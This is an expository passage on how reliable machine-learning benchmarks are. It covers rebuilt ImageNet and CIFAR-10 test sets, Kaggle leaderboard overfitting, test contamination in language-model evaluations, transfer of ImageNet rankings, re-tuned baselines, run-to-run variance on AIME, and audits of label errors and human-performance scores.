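| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

By top-5 accuracy, the best ImageNet model fell from 96 to 90 percent, which wiped out about five years of recorded progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones:

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \;\; \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \;\; \text{(ImageNet)}$$

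An ImageNet model that scores 80 percent on the old test should score about 69 percent on the new one, and a model that scores 70 percent should score about 57.5 percent. The ten-point lead grows to about 11 points.

AutoAugment's lead over the ResNet on CIFAR-10 grew from 4.9 points on the old pictures to 10.3 on the new ones. Heavy overfitting would have shrunk that lead. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old pictures, the newest models would have benefited most from the fitting and would have lost most of their advantage on new pictures.

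Recht and colleagues conclude that newer models are more robust, but that depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in error. AutoAugment lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the random-features model's error rate less than doubled. AutoAugment still outperformed the older models on pictures that nobody could have tuned it for.

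### The dispute over the drop

To explain the lower scores, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts: the effect of adaptive reuse, a real difference between the two sets of pictures, and chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. They thought adaptive reuse was an unlikely cause because of the pattern just described, so the remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of pictures.

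The team had tried hard to match the difficulty of the original pictures. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and its selection frequency is the share who said it belonged to its category. Selection frequency averaged 0.73 in the new test and 0.71 in the original, so the new pictures should have been no harder. The team also made two easier versions from the same candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the version with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points above it on the version with 0.93. All three versions had correct labels, but the choice among them moved scores by 14 points, about the full range of scores among neural networks since AlexNet.

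Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

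Votes from ten workers are a similarly noisy measurement. Most Flickr search results are poorer examples than the pictures in ImageNet, so a Flickr picture's high share of votes is more likely to be due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. This time the original pictures averaged 85.2 percent of the votes and the new ones 80.7 percent, so the new pictures were harder, although they had been chosen to match the originals. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

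The correction relies on a statistical model of the workers' votes, and simpler methods left 4.6 or 5.7 points of the drop unexplained. But when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' own data with five votes per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

The remaining few points could come from adaptive reuse, other differences between the pictures, or both. Recht and colleagues had acknowledged that reuse might lower all models' scores on the new test set by the same amount without changing their ranking. Detecting that would require two test sets drawn at random from the same pool, with one kept secret for years. They knew of no such pair for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

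### Kaggle's hidden halves and SQuAD's new sources

Kaggle had routinely created such pairs by randomly splitting each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Because the split is random, a consistent gap between the scores would point to adaptive reuse rather than harder data.

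The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores agreed closely across all submissions, and in the exception the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest competitions showed a gap of about one point, and in one of these the private scores were higher. Two smaller competitions had larger gaps, but one had only 90 public test items and the other had recordings from only seven people.

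One of the large competitions, run by the insurer Allstate, had 24,532 submissions ($k$) and 59,657 public test items ($n$). For these numbers, the formula for fixed models gives a margin of 1.1 points, while the worst case, $\sqrt{k/n}$, is 64 points. The public scores of the top submissions were too high by about one point, far less than the worst case.

Roelofs and colleagues found more gaps than chance should produce, especially among the best submissions. But their calculation treated submissions as independent, when many competitors use the same software. Also, with very large test sets, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Some overfitting probably occurred, but not enough to matter much unless the leading teams were almost tied.

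In 2020, John Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for the language benchmark SQuAD, using text from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews (lecture slides, *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning*, University of Washington, 2021). SQuAD's original passages also came from Wikipedia, so the new Wikipedia set directly tests whether reuse of the original test set had led to overfitting. Miller and colleagues found no sign that it had. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times set, 14.0 on the Reddit set and 17.4 on the Amazon set. Switching from encyclopedia articles to product reviews therefore lowered scores more than years of leaderboard competition had.

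In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues list similar results for MNIST and the Netflix Prize. They caution that most of the evidence comes from classification, and that reuse may be a bigger problem for tests where a model predicts a quantity. The studies are also not fully independent, since Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote those on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Kaggle and SQuAD. But other researchers did the MNIST study, and Engstrom and colleagues disputed the size of the drop on ImageNet, not the order of the models.

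### Why the worst case did not occur

Blum and Hardt suggest that careful researchers in effect run the Ladder by hand. If they use the test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the old best, and otherwise ignore the score, they learn very little about individual test questions. Reviewers' demand for new records may have helped here, despite its obvious drawbacks. But researchers can't have followed this practice very strictly, since many papers report small gains without checking whether they are due to chance.

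Another explanation is that the models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about a picture. If two models have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and make their mistakes independently, this should happen with probability

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

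If two models with the average accuracy of 75.6 percent made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63 percent of the pictures. Across all pairs of models, the expected rate of such agreement was 62 percent, but the actual rate was 85 percent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8 percent of the pictures and wrong on the same 4.7 percent.

When models make the same mistakes, testing another one adds little risk of a misleading score. The usual formula treats each model as a separate risk. A sharper version allows about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the risk of a one-point error exceeds 5 percent. Mania and colleagues raised that limit about fourfold by accounting for the similarity between models. Under the stronger assumption that models differ only on the harder images, the limit rose to 100 million. These figures apply to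 models fixed in advance, but a higher limit also helps with adaptive reuse, where the count must include models that could have been built but weren't.

The number of categories probably matters too. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in a thousand among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so random answer sheets reveal much less about ImageNet's key. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work to this effect. It studied automated searches for the best training settings and found that about 60 percent showed no harm from repeated use of the same validation data. In the rest, the search chose settings that did worse on fresh data than others it had already tried.

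These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. They also depend on how people behave, so a company that deliberately exploited a leaderboard, or an automated search that submitted very unusual models, could still do much more damage than the studies found.

### Rankings as the main product

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and two of the studies above, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings, not scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Hardt cites the rebuilt tests and also ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, on which the main ImageNet models ranked in the same order.

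A ranking is more stable than a score for two reasons. First, if new pictures are harder by about the same amount for every model, all the scores fall together. Second, the models answer the same questions, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. For example, if two equally accurate models agree on 85 percent of 10,000 test pictures, in Mania and colleagues' sense, chance moves the difference between their scores by up to about 0.8 points (a 95 percent margin). If their mistakes were independent, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

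Rankings of nearly equal models are still unreliable. On the old ImageNet images, PNASNet ranked first and NASNet fourth, 0.4 points behind. On the new images, NASNet ranked first, although the two models' scores were the same to one decimal place. A record set by a few tenths of a point therefore depends on the least reliable part of the ranking.

Hardt's argument also requires that no model had a special advantage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting training settings directly on test data as common practice, and suggests that researchers consider the comparison fair if their rivals do it too. That would be reasonable if everyone gained equally, but a laboratory that can pay for a thousand trial runs will usually gain more than one that can pay for ten.

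### When the test is in the training data

The ImageNet results came from models trained on mostly the same data, which didn't include the test. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and people outside the company that built a model usually can't check what was in them. Adaptive reuse gives researchers information about a test one score at a time. If a model trains on a page that lists the questions with their answers, it can learn all of them at once, and none of the bounds above applies.

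Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of unfamiliar questions correctly and has memorised a share $c$ of the test. Its score is $c + (1-c)a$, which is too high by $c(1-a)$. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent that has memorised a fifth of the questions scores 68 percent. It would rank above a model that gets 65 percent without having seen any of the questions, so contamination can reverse a ranking as well as inflate a score.

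Contamination is older than language models. Liao and colleagues report that 10 percent of the test images in CIFAR-100, the 100-category counterpart of CIFAR-10, had duplicates in the training set, and that performance fell by up to 14 percent in relative terms without them. That figure presumably refers to the error rate, which might rise from 20 to about 23 percent, because a tenth of the images could hardly lower a good model's accuracy by that much.

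In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI repeated the rebuilding experiment for language models. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of primary-school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones scored about the same on both sets. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

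The 8-point drop on GSM8K is smaller than the drop on ImageNet, but it is more worrying for anyone who wants to rank models. Every ImageNet model lost between 11 and 14 points, so their ranking stayed the same. On GSM8K, some models lost almost nothing and others lost 8 points, which is enough to reorder them.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2025. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model for mathematics, the first 60 percent of each question in a popular test called MATH-500. It completed 54.6 percent of the questions exactly as written, but none of those in a test published after the model's release. We can't tell from this how much of its score came from memory, since a model may also be able to work out the answer to a problem it has seen. But its scores on MATH-500 are poor evidence of how well it can solve new problems.

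Besides contamination in this strict sense, Hardt is concerned that a company can train a model on many problems that resemble a test's without including any of the test's questions. This teaches real skills, but it makes the comparison unfair if a rival's model had less of this training. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on material for the task before testing it. Outsiders can do this with models whose developers publish the weights, but often not with a company's best models.

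*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, recommends a stricter rule: researchers should treat test data as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question sent to it. The company may not train on those questions, so researchers who follow the rule will discard some tests that are still sound, but an outsider usually can't tell which ones.

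The paper proposes replacing fixed test sets with repeatable procedures for producing new ones, ideally in competitions where all teams face the new questions at the same time. WMT has long worked similarly. But anyone who wants to measure progress has to rerun the older systems on each new test.

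## Controlled comparisons on other data and with equal tuning

Several groups have tested whether the networks that perform best on ImageNet also perform best on other data, such as eye scans and satellite images. This is a harder test for a network designed for ImageNet than new photographs of the same 1,000 categories. Other groups have rerun published methods under equal conditions to see whether the best scores came from the methods themselves.

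### From ImageNet to other pictures

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6 and 80.8 percent, on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures. They tested each network in three ways: freezing the ImageNet-trained network and training only a simple classifier on its output, fine-tuning it (continuing to train the whole network on the new pictures), and training the same design from scratch.

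The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new data was 0.99 with frozen networks and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Kornblith and colleagues measured accuracy $p$ in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts about the same as one from 98 to 98.7 percent. They also averaged each network's results over all 12 datasets, which evens out variation between datasets, so the correlation on any single dataset is likely to be weaker.

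The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all the networks the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the publicly released versions, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a handful of training settings, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from putting nearly all its probability on one answer. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but the best ones improved results on the other datasets by about as much as replacing the worst of the 16 networks with the best. A developer who tuned only for ImageNet could easily have picked settings that did worse on those datasets.

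Training from scratch gave a weaker correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images and 0.86 on the larger ones.

All 12 datasets had come from the web, like ImageNet. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, therefore chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, and tuned each one extensively. Over the whole range, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on the new tasks, but most of the benefit disappeared among networks above 70 percent. The table converts their reported slopes into the gain associated with ten more points on ImageNet, with every metric on a 0–100 scale.

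| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite result means little, because most of the networks already scored above 99 percent. Scores on the eye-disease and cassava-leaf tasks could still improve, but a better ImageNet network wasn't the way to improve them. On the eye-disease task, with more training data, larger images and more varied distortions of the training pictures, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 on the competition's measure of agreement with doctors, and a 152-layer one scored 0.890. The competition's winners had reached 0.936, partly by combining several networks.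 On cassava leaves, the winning competitor got 89.5 percent from one modern network and 89.4 from MobileNet, which was designed for phones, but 91.3 from a combination of networks.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have preferred the same designs if the field had developed around another dataset. They picked 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet categories, such as "cleats", and collected 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s.

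The nine networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, about 40 percent for AlexNet and 60 percent for the best network, compared with 57 and 85 percent on ImageNet. But the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the other networks' relative gains matched almost as closely. Since Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, they could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every network the same tuning budget and set the rules in advance.

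### Why the transfer results differ

Part of the explanation is that nine designs spread over 28 points of ImageNet accuracy are easy to rank. Fang and colleagues also found an upward trend when they included the weakest networks. But range can't explain why their results differ from Kornblith's, because all of Kornblith's networks were above 71 percent. The experimental procedure can't explain the difference either, because Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the earlier study with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation.

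The remaining explanation is the images themselves. Fang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy well on other web images but poorly on images from clinics, farms and satellites. By a standard measure of the difference between image collections, their six datasets are further from ImageNet than Kornblith's 12. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the task that gained the most uses microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, while the cassava leaf task, which uses fairly ordinary photographs, gained almost nothing. Different things probably limit accuracy on different tasks, and a better network helps only if the network was the limiting factor.

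The amount of training data also matters, at least for networks trained from scratch. ImageNot has about a million images, but on Kornblith's small datasets the ImageNet ranking did not predict the networks' ranking well.

Finally, Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were available in the main software libraries, which they took as a sign of influence. People presumably keep using designs that have worked on their own data, so this choice favours networks that transfer well. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) avoids that selection by using 500 randomly sampled convolutional networks, trained from scratch on each dataset. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on the Insects dataset but tended to do worse on the Powerline dataset. Few researchers would publish a randomly sampled network, so this is weak evidence against the published record, but it does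 show that a design can suit ImageNet without suiting images in general.

So ImageNet rank is a rough first filter for choosing among recent networks for a new kind of image. On four of Fang's six tasks, a network's average result on the other five predicted its performance better than its ImageNet accuracy did. The practical tasks evidently shared something that ImageNet didn't measure.

### Old methods with new tuning

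Researchers who report a record usually claim that their new idea caused it. That claim is justified only if the older methods had an equal chance to do well. Every network has hyperparameters, which are settings its developers choose before training, such as how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers naturally spend more time tuning these for their own method than for the older ones.

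Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic search to choose the settings for three kinds of language model. The oldest was the LSTM, a 1997 design. Researchers designed the second, the recurrent highway network (RHN), and a program found the third, known as NAS, by searching through thousands of candidates. The table gives their perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for versions with 24 to 28 million parameters.

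| Model | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point typically changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead was small but real. They admit that their procedure might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it well and nobody had done the same for the LSTM. Another group working at the same time got an LSTM's perplexity down to 57.3, which supports their explanation.

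Results on a second dataset, Wikitext-2, show how much tuning can matter. A small LSTM scored 83.2 there with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank and 69.1 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2. This 14-point difference is larger than the 10-point gap between the LSTM and the RHN when both were properly tuned.

Metric learning had this problem for years. Researchers in the field train networks to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for image search and face verification. The methods differ mainly in the loss, the formula that measures the network's error during training. Recent papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested that loss and 13 other methods. They used the same underlying network throughout, gave each method 50 rounds of automatic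 tuning without using the test data, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

On a dataset of birds, the contrastive loss ranked a picture of the right species first 68.1 percent of the time, the best result of the 14 methods when Musgrave and colleagues combined four networks per method. On cars it scored 81.8 percent, against 85.5 for the best newer method, and on products from online shops it scored 73.1, against 76.2. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as roughly flat. That slightly understates the newer methods' gains, since their leads on cars and products are well outside the margin of error, but those leads are only three or four points, far less than a doubling.

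They found several causes for the exaggeration:

- Some authors gave their own method a stronger network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 while its rivals used GoogleNet. On the bird dataset, ResNet50 scored 48.7 percent before any metric learning and GoogleNet 41.1.
- A 2016 paper had implemented the old losses badly, and later authors copied its low scores instead of running the losses themselves.
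- Most authors had no validation set. They checked test accuracy throughout training and reported the best value.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, did a similar check on the Transformer. They put dozens of proposed changes into one codebase and tested them on translation, summarisation and other language tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or were first developed in that same codebase. Faulty reimplementation could also explain why so few changes helped, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

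Unlike Melis and Musgrave, they kept the hyperparameters fixed. This tests whether a change works when somebody adds it to an existing system without retuning, which is what most users want to know. But it puts changes that need different settings at a disadvantage.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters, again without separate tuning. They count 20 modifications, including the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, five were clearly worse than the baseline and only two were better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because the best of 19 useless changes would look about 0.4 points better than average by luck alone. One of the two successful methods raised average accuracy over 12 tests by 0.9 points. The other gained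 less, and it broke down during training in a model with 3 billion parameters.

Even the count of two successes may be too high. Zhao and colleagues estimated the random variation from three runs of the baseline, which is too few to measure it well. If the true variation were twice as large, the second method's gain would not be statistically significant even before the correction. They also ran the best method three times, and comparing those runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.005, which is above the 0.0026 threshold for 19 comparisons.

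### When a gain is a few questions

Suppose two models take a 500-question test and the new one scores two percentage points higher, a difference of ten questions. Suppose also that the new model alone is right on 30 questions, the old one alone is right on 20, and their results match on the rest. If the models were equally good, each of those 50 questions would be like a coin toss. Fifty tosses split 30 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction, about one time in five, so the two-point gain is weak evidence that the new model is better.

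In general, if exactly one of the two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

at the usual 95 percent level. In the example $d$ is 0.1, and the formula gives 2.8 points. The test would need about 960 questions to bring this down to two.

Some popular tests are far smaller. The school mathematics test AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a single run can't show a two-point gain. If two models differ on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 16 points.

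Language models add another source of chance because they usually pick words partly at random, so they can solve a problem on one attempt but not on the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily score between 19 and 38 percent. Changing the hardware moved another model's score by up to 8 points.

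Several groups had tried to improve this model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs under the same conditions, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME 2024, none of them significantly better than the original. DeepScaleR, another of the retrained models, still beat the original. It scored 37.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 percent on AIME 2025, where the original scored 22.3 percent.

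Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions by a stronger one, did better. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 26.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 percent for the model it started from. These gains are too large to be explained by lucky runs, but the method requires a stronger model to copy, so they don't show that supervised fine-tuning would be the better way to build the strongest model.

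Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning overfits to older tests. The evidence from FastCuRL is weak, because its gain shrank from 7.6 points on AIME 2024 to 4.7 on AIME 2025, a difference that could be chance. The evidence from LIMR is stronger. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7 to 30.7 percent on the 2024 problems but left it at 7.8 percent on the 2025 problems, slightly below its starting score of 8.7. Contamination may also have played a part, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete MATH-500 questions from memory.

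Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 points of variation to about 1.5. But every run uses the same 30 exam problems, so a model that happens to suit them will keep its advantage however often researchers repeat the test.

### The same failures across fields

The review by Liao and colleagues draws on 107 papers that examine evaluation in different parts of machine learning. It repeatedly finds neglected older methods matching or beating newer ones. In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorisation, which the Netflix Prize had made famous, beat all the newer methods in the comparison. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 was better than every neural approach up to 2019. On some tables of patient data, logistic regression, a basic statistical method, did as well as deep networks.

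Sometimes a new method does better for reasons other than its main idea. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, came with several small programming improvements over its predecessor, TRPO. Adding these to TRPO helped more than switching to PPO's main idea. Researchers who credited the whole gain to that idea would have drawn the wrong lesson for further research.

Liao and colleagues deliberately collected critical studies, so we can't use their list to estimate what share of published gains is false. The list does show that the problem occurs in more than one field and with more than one kind of model. They also found that more than 65 percent of a random sample of 103 papers from four leading conferences tested their methods on three datasets or fewer. Most authors therefore leave it to others to find out whether a gain carries over to other data.

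### Long-run gains and single gains

Networks can have improved a lot even if many of the reported improvements were doubtful, because the two findings concern differences of very different sizes. AlexNet and the best network in the ImageNot study are 28 points apart on ImageNet, and no plausible amount of luck or tuning could produce that gap. The typical new method beats the previous record by a point or less, which either could produce.

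Narang and colleagues point out that the most widely used Transformers contain few of the many changes people have proposed. One that did help in their tests, a component called SwiGLU, was part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues tried to improve five years later. Other groups' experience with a method seems to be a second test, slower and harder to pass than a comparison in the inventors' own paper.

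This filter works best when many people use a method for their own purposes. It failed for years in metric learning because researchers who copied the same low scores for old loss functions repeated the same mistake, and each new paper seemed to confirm the others. The underlying networks did improve, mostly through advances in general image recognition, but metric learning researchers credited much of that improvement to their own loss functions.

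## Audits of test questions, answer keys and human-level claims

Even researchers who tune a comparison carefully take the answer key on trust, along with any human score listed beside the models' scores. Several groups have checked both by hand, reviewing individual questions to see whether the official answers were right and tracing where the human scores came from.

### One person's score on ImageNet

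The usual figure for human performance on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1 percent, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues drew 1,500 test images at random and showed each one on a web page beside the full list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures per category. Their annotator practised on 500 other images, then labelled the 1,500 at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8 percent on the same images. The annotator alone was right on 72 images, and the network alone was right on 46. If they were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 50.

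A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and missed 12.0 percent. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, only five, or 2.4 percent, were missed by both. "Human error" on ImageNet could therefore be 12, 5 or 2.4 percent, depending on how much people practise and whether they may pool their answers.

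*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result to beat the 5.1 percent figure. Its network had an error rate of 4.94 percent, 0.16 points below the human error rate, which has a margin of error of about 1.1 points because it was measured on 1,500 images. The paper adds that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, written 11 years later, gives about 5 percent as the error of "a trained human" without saying that this was one person, and it says a later network, ResNet, was the first to do better.

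The kinds of mistakes each made are more informative than the totals. About 37 percent of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another 24 percent came from forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet was less prone to both kinds of error, but it more often misclassified small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, which the annotator rarely got wrong. ImageNet has many dog breeds and few drawings, so people would have compared better with the network on a test with a different mix of images.

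### Wrong labels and incomplete labels

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 99.7 percent of ImageNet's labels were correct, but later audits of the 50,000 validation images found many more errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 5,440 suspicious images and showed each to five crowdworkers. For 2,916 images, about 6 percent of the validation set, fewer than three of the five accepted the official label. Experts then checked a sample of the images that the network had not flagged and found fault with 16 percent of them, which raised the estimated error rate to about 20 percent.

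But many of these labels are incomplete rather than wrong. Northcutt and colleagues also count an image as an error if it clearly shows a second category besides the official one. Without those images, their expert figures imply an error rate of about 9 percent. The most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar rate. Its seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images and found about 12 percent of the official labels wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the images show more than one category.

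Some labeling errors are hard to find. ImageNet labels one snake a Saharan horned viper, but Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same. Their annotators were not wildlife experts, so the new labels presumably contain similar mistakes.

### How models learned the labels' quirks

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that wrong labels lower some models' scores more than others', which distorts comparisons between models. From 19 models they chose six that together proposed nearly all the correct labels. Wherever any of the six disagreed with the official label, five people judged which of the proposed labels applied. Under the new score, a model's answer is correct if it matches any label that these people accepted. Each extra point on the old labels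 went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

A model can score higher on the old labels without scoring higher on the new ones. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard. All four labels are correct, but the official one is "desktop computer" because ImageNet's makers found the picture by searching for that term. A model that switches its answer from "monitor" to "desktop computer" gains a point only under the old labels, because the new ones accept both answers. It has learned something about how ImageNet's makers collected pictures, but it doesn't recognise anything it missed before.

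Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official label on 29.9 percent of the desktop-computer pictures. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched it on 71.1 percent. VGG16, a design from 2014, matched it on 60.0 percent, so much of the rise above chance came early. Random choice is also a low standard, because people asked to name the main object in such a picture would probably say "computer" more often than "desk". The falling slope is therefore better evidence about the late gains than these pictures are.

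Not all of the late progress was of this kind. By 2020 the best models were a better guide to what people saw in the images than the official labels were. When Beyer and colleagues combined the top three models, the combination agreed with the new labels on 91.2 percent of the images, more often than the official labels did.

Northcutt and colleagues found that removing label errors from the test hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks. The ranking changed greatly when they scored the networks only on mislabelled images for which people had agreed on a better label. NASNet, first on the original labels, came 29th on the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. This result probably overstates how much label errors distort rankings, because a ResNet-50 had picked out the suspicious images, and an image entered this group only if people preferred that network's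 guess to the official label. That gave an advantage to ResNet-50 itself, which came second, and to its close relatives.

The fuller audit by Volkov and colleagues avoids this bias and still finds a reversal. On the 2,763 single-category images whose official label was wrong, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is right 46 percent of the time, and EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, is right 36 percent of the time. The annotators saw models' suggestions while they worked, which may have nudged them towards answers that such models give. Over the whole set, GPT-5.4 scores 72.5 percent on the old key and 77.6 on the new one, while EVA-02 goes from 91.3 to 91.4 percent. EVA-02 still leads by nearly 14 points on the new key, so knowing the labellers' habits accounts for only a small part of its advantage.

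### What SQuAD's human score measured

SQuAD's human score came from crowdworkers who answered questions at a suggested pace of five every two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human entry and scored it against the others. Models are scored against all the answers, including the second. Because only the best match counts, this extra answer can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

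People lose marks when they highlight more or less text than others did. Their F1 on the development set was 93.9 for dates, which have obvious boundaries, but 82.4 for verb phrases. A program trained on 80,000 such answers can raise its score by learning where crowdworkers usually start and stop highlighting, which has little to do with reading.

The human score also varied with the method. The original test figure was 86.8 F1, but *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) lists 91.2. For the development questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues give 90.5, while *NewsQA* (2016) uses a different calculation and puts human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. The leads over people that Microsoft and Alibaba publicised in January 2018 were only 0.35 and 0.14 points of exact match. Calculating the human score in another reasonable way could have shifted it by many times those margins, enough to create or erase such a lead.

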